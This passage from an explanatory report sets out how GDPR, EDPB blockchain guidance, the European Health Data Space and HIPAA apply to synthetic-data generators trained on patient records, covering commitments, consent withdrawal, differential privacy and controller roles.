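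- **A plain hash** is easy to guess. A ten-digit patient number has at most ten billion possible values, and a graphics processor can hash them all in seconds. Mixing in a long secret number prevents this, and deleting the secret later should break the link to the patient. Until then, the hash is personal data.
- **A commitment** can hide the value completely, even from an attacker with unlimited computing power.

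In a Pedersen commitment, a standard scheme of the last kind, the hospital picks a secret random number $r$ for its value $m$ and publishes

$$C = g^m h^r \bmod p$$

where $g$, $h$ and $p$ are public and "mod $p$" means the remainder after division by $p$. With $g = 2$, $h = 3$ and $p = 23$, the value 4 and the secret 7 give 16 × 2,187 = 34,992, which leaves a remainder of 9. The value 6 and the secret 4 give 64 × 81 = 5,184, which also leaves 9. Any other value from 0 to 10 can produce a 9 too, so the entry reveals nothing once the hospital has deleted the value and the secret. Real schemes use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that the hospital can't find a second pair and change its story.

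If model updates count as personal data, the EDPB's advice rules out using prototypes that write them to a ledger, such as OmniLytics and the Norwegian registries' design, at least for EU patients.

The EDPB also prefers permissioned blockchains, because they make it clearer who is responsible. An organisation that wants a public one should document its reasons and consider whether it needs a blockchain at all. Some respondents to the consultation complained that this amounted to a ban on public blockchains, but the EDPB (2026) kept the recommendation.

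### What withdrawing consent can still change

Suppose Anna agreed to let her hospital train the generator on her file and withdraws her consent a year later. Under the GDPR, her withdrawal doesn't make the earlier training unlawful. The hospital has to leave her file out of further training and normally has to delete any copy it kept only for training. It can keep her treatment records, because it holds them on a different legal basis.

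If the finished generator is anonymous, it contains no personal data to erase. Otherwise, Anna may be able to demand erasure, though the GDPR makes an exception for research that erasure would seriously impair. The hospitals can't delete her record from the generator as they could delete a row from a table. The sure way to remove its influence is to train again without it, and the drug company would have to replace its copy too.

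Retraining the generator without Anna's record can also expose her. Anyone who has both the old and new generators can compare them, and if only she withdrew, the differences may come from her record. With differential privacy, the hospitals would have less reason to retrain, because the original generator would already be much like one trained without her record.

Consent is harder to handle on a blockchain, because the record of Anna's agreement is itself personal data. So is the wallet address that received her payment, if someone can link it to her. The EDPB advises against relying on consent when individuals must make transactions themselves and the blockchain offers no way to delete their data. This is a problem for markets where individuals sell their own data, such as Vana. Three hospitals that trade with a drug company mostly avoid it, since their addresses identify organisations.

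### A secure room instead of a federation

The EU has created an official alternative for health research, the European Health Data Space. The regulation behind it entered into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on research use apply from March 2029. Under it, a drug company can apply to a national health data access body for a permit to use health data for purposes that include training algorithms. If the body approves, hospitals must supply the data, and the company's researchers work on them inside a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which they may take only non-personal results.

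For the three hospitals, this would mean copying their records to one supervised environment. The generator could train on all 1,000 records at once, which avoids the quality problems of averaging and the leaks from updates. But the researchers could see records, usually with names replaced by codes, and the environment would become a target for theft.

The generator would still have to be non-personal before the company could take it out. Staff who review results at such a facility can spot a group of only two patients in a table of averages, but they can't check a million parameters that way. They would need the kind of evidence the EDPB asks for, such as attack tests or a DP guarantee. Alternatively, they could release only synthetic records made with DP.

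Patients can opt out without giving a reason, but this does not affect permits the authorities have already granted. NHS England's pause of the Foresight project, which also ran in a secure environment, shows why rules on permission matter.

According to Jacquemin (2025), it was still uncertain in January 2025 how federated training would fit into the new system. Jacquemin describes STRONG-AYA, a project on cancer in teenagers and young adults, in which a researcher's query travels to each hospital's database in turn. Several secure environments could also act as participants in federated training.

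### American rules for records and for DP claims

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets hospitals share health data freely once they de-identify it by one of two methods.

With the Safe Harbor method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, and all dates except the year. It may keep the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from the remaining data. Anna's record could therefore keep her year of birth, her sex, her area and her rare diagnosis. If nobody else in the dataset shares that combination, the record would fail the EDPB's first criterion, which concerns unique combinations, and would need further analysis before anyone could call it anonymous.

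The other method is Expert Determination, in which a statistical expert documents that the risk of identification by the expected recipient is very small. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "very small". This method suits a generator better because an expert can consider a privacy budget and attack tests, whereas the list of 18 identifiers was written for records, and a set of parameters has no such fields to remove.

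HIPAA is also narrower in scope than the GDPR. It applies to healthcare providers, insurers, data clearinghouses and their contractors, so people who upload their own sleep or fertility data to a data market generally lose its protection. Patients can revoke an authorisation, but the revocation doesn't apply to what a hospital has already done in reliance on it.

An expert can judge a differential privacy claim using the guidance by Near, Darais and colleagues, which NIST published in final form in March 2025. The guidance isn't binding and doesn't certify products. It arranges the questions to ask as a pyramid, with the privacy budget and the protected unit at the top. Weaknesses lower down, such as a faulty algorithm or poor security for the raw data, undermine the guarantee at the top, as the exact averages did for the tumour generator that Filienko and colleagues tested.

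### Who answers for the patients' data

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor acts on a controller's instructions. Several organisations that decide together are joint controllers. For a generator trained through a market, the roles would probably look like this:

| Party | Likely role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The three hospitals | Joint controllers | They plan the training together |
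| A company hired to combine updates | Processor | It follows the hospitals' instructions |
| The same company, if it also improves its own product with the updates | Controller for that use | It has its own purpose |
| The drug company that orders the training | Possibly a joint controller | It helps decide the purpose and supplies the program |
| The computers that keep the ledger | Depends on the blockchain | Some only check entries, while others decide what to include or change the rules |

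The drug company could be a joint controller even though it never sees a record, because the EDPB points to a court ruling that an organisation can be one without any access to the data. The EDPB also applies the court's view that hospitals must tell patients who will receive their data, even if the data will be anonymous for the recipient. The hospitals would therefore still have to tell patients about the generator, even if they kept the files on site.

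For public blockchains, the EDPB encourages node operators to form a consortium or another legal entity that can act as controller. If a smart contract makes a decision that significantly affects a person, such as refusing a payment, the GDPR may require that the person can contest the decision and have a human review it, even after the contract has run.

These roles matter most when something goes wrong. Joint controllers must agree on who does what, but a patient can exercise her rights against any of them. She can also claim full compensation from any one controller responsible for the harm, which can then recover the others' shares. Three hospitals with a signed agreement know whom to ask, but a hospital that trained through an open market would first have to find out who the other controllers were.
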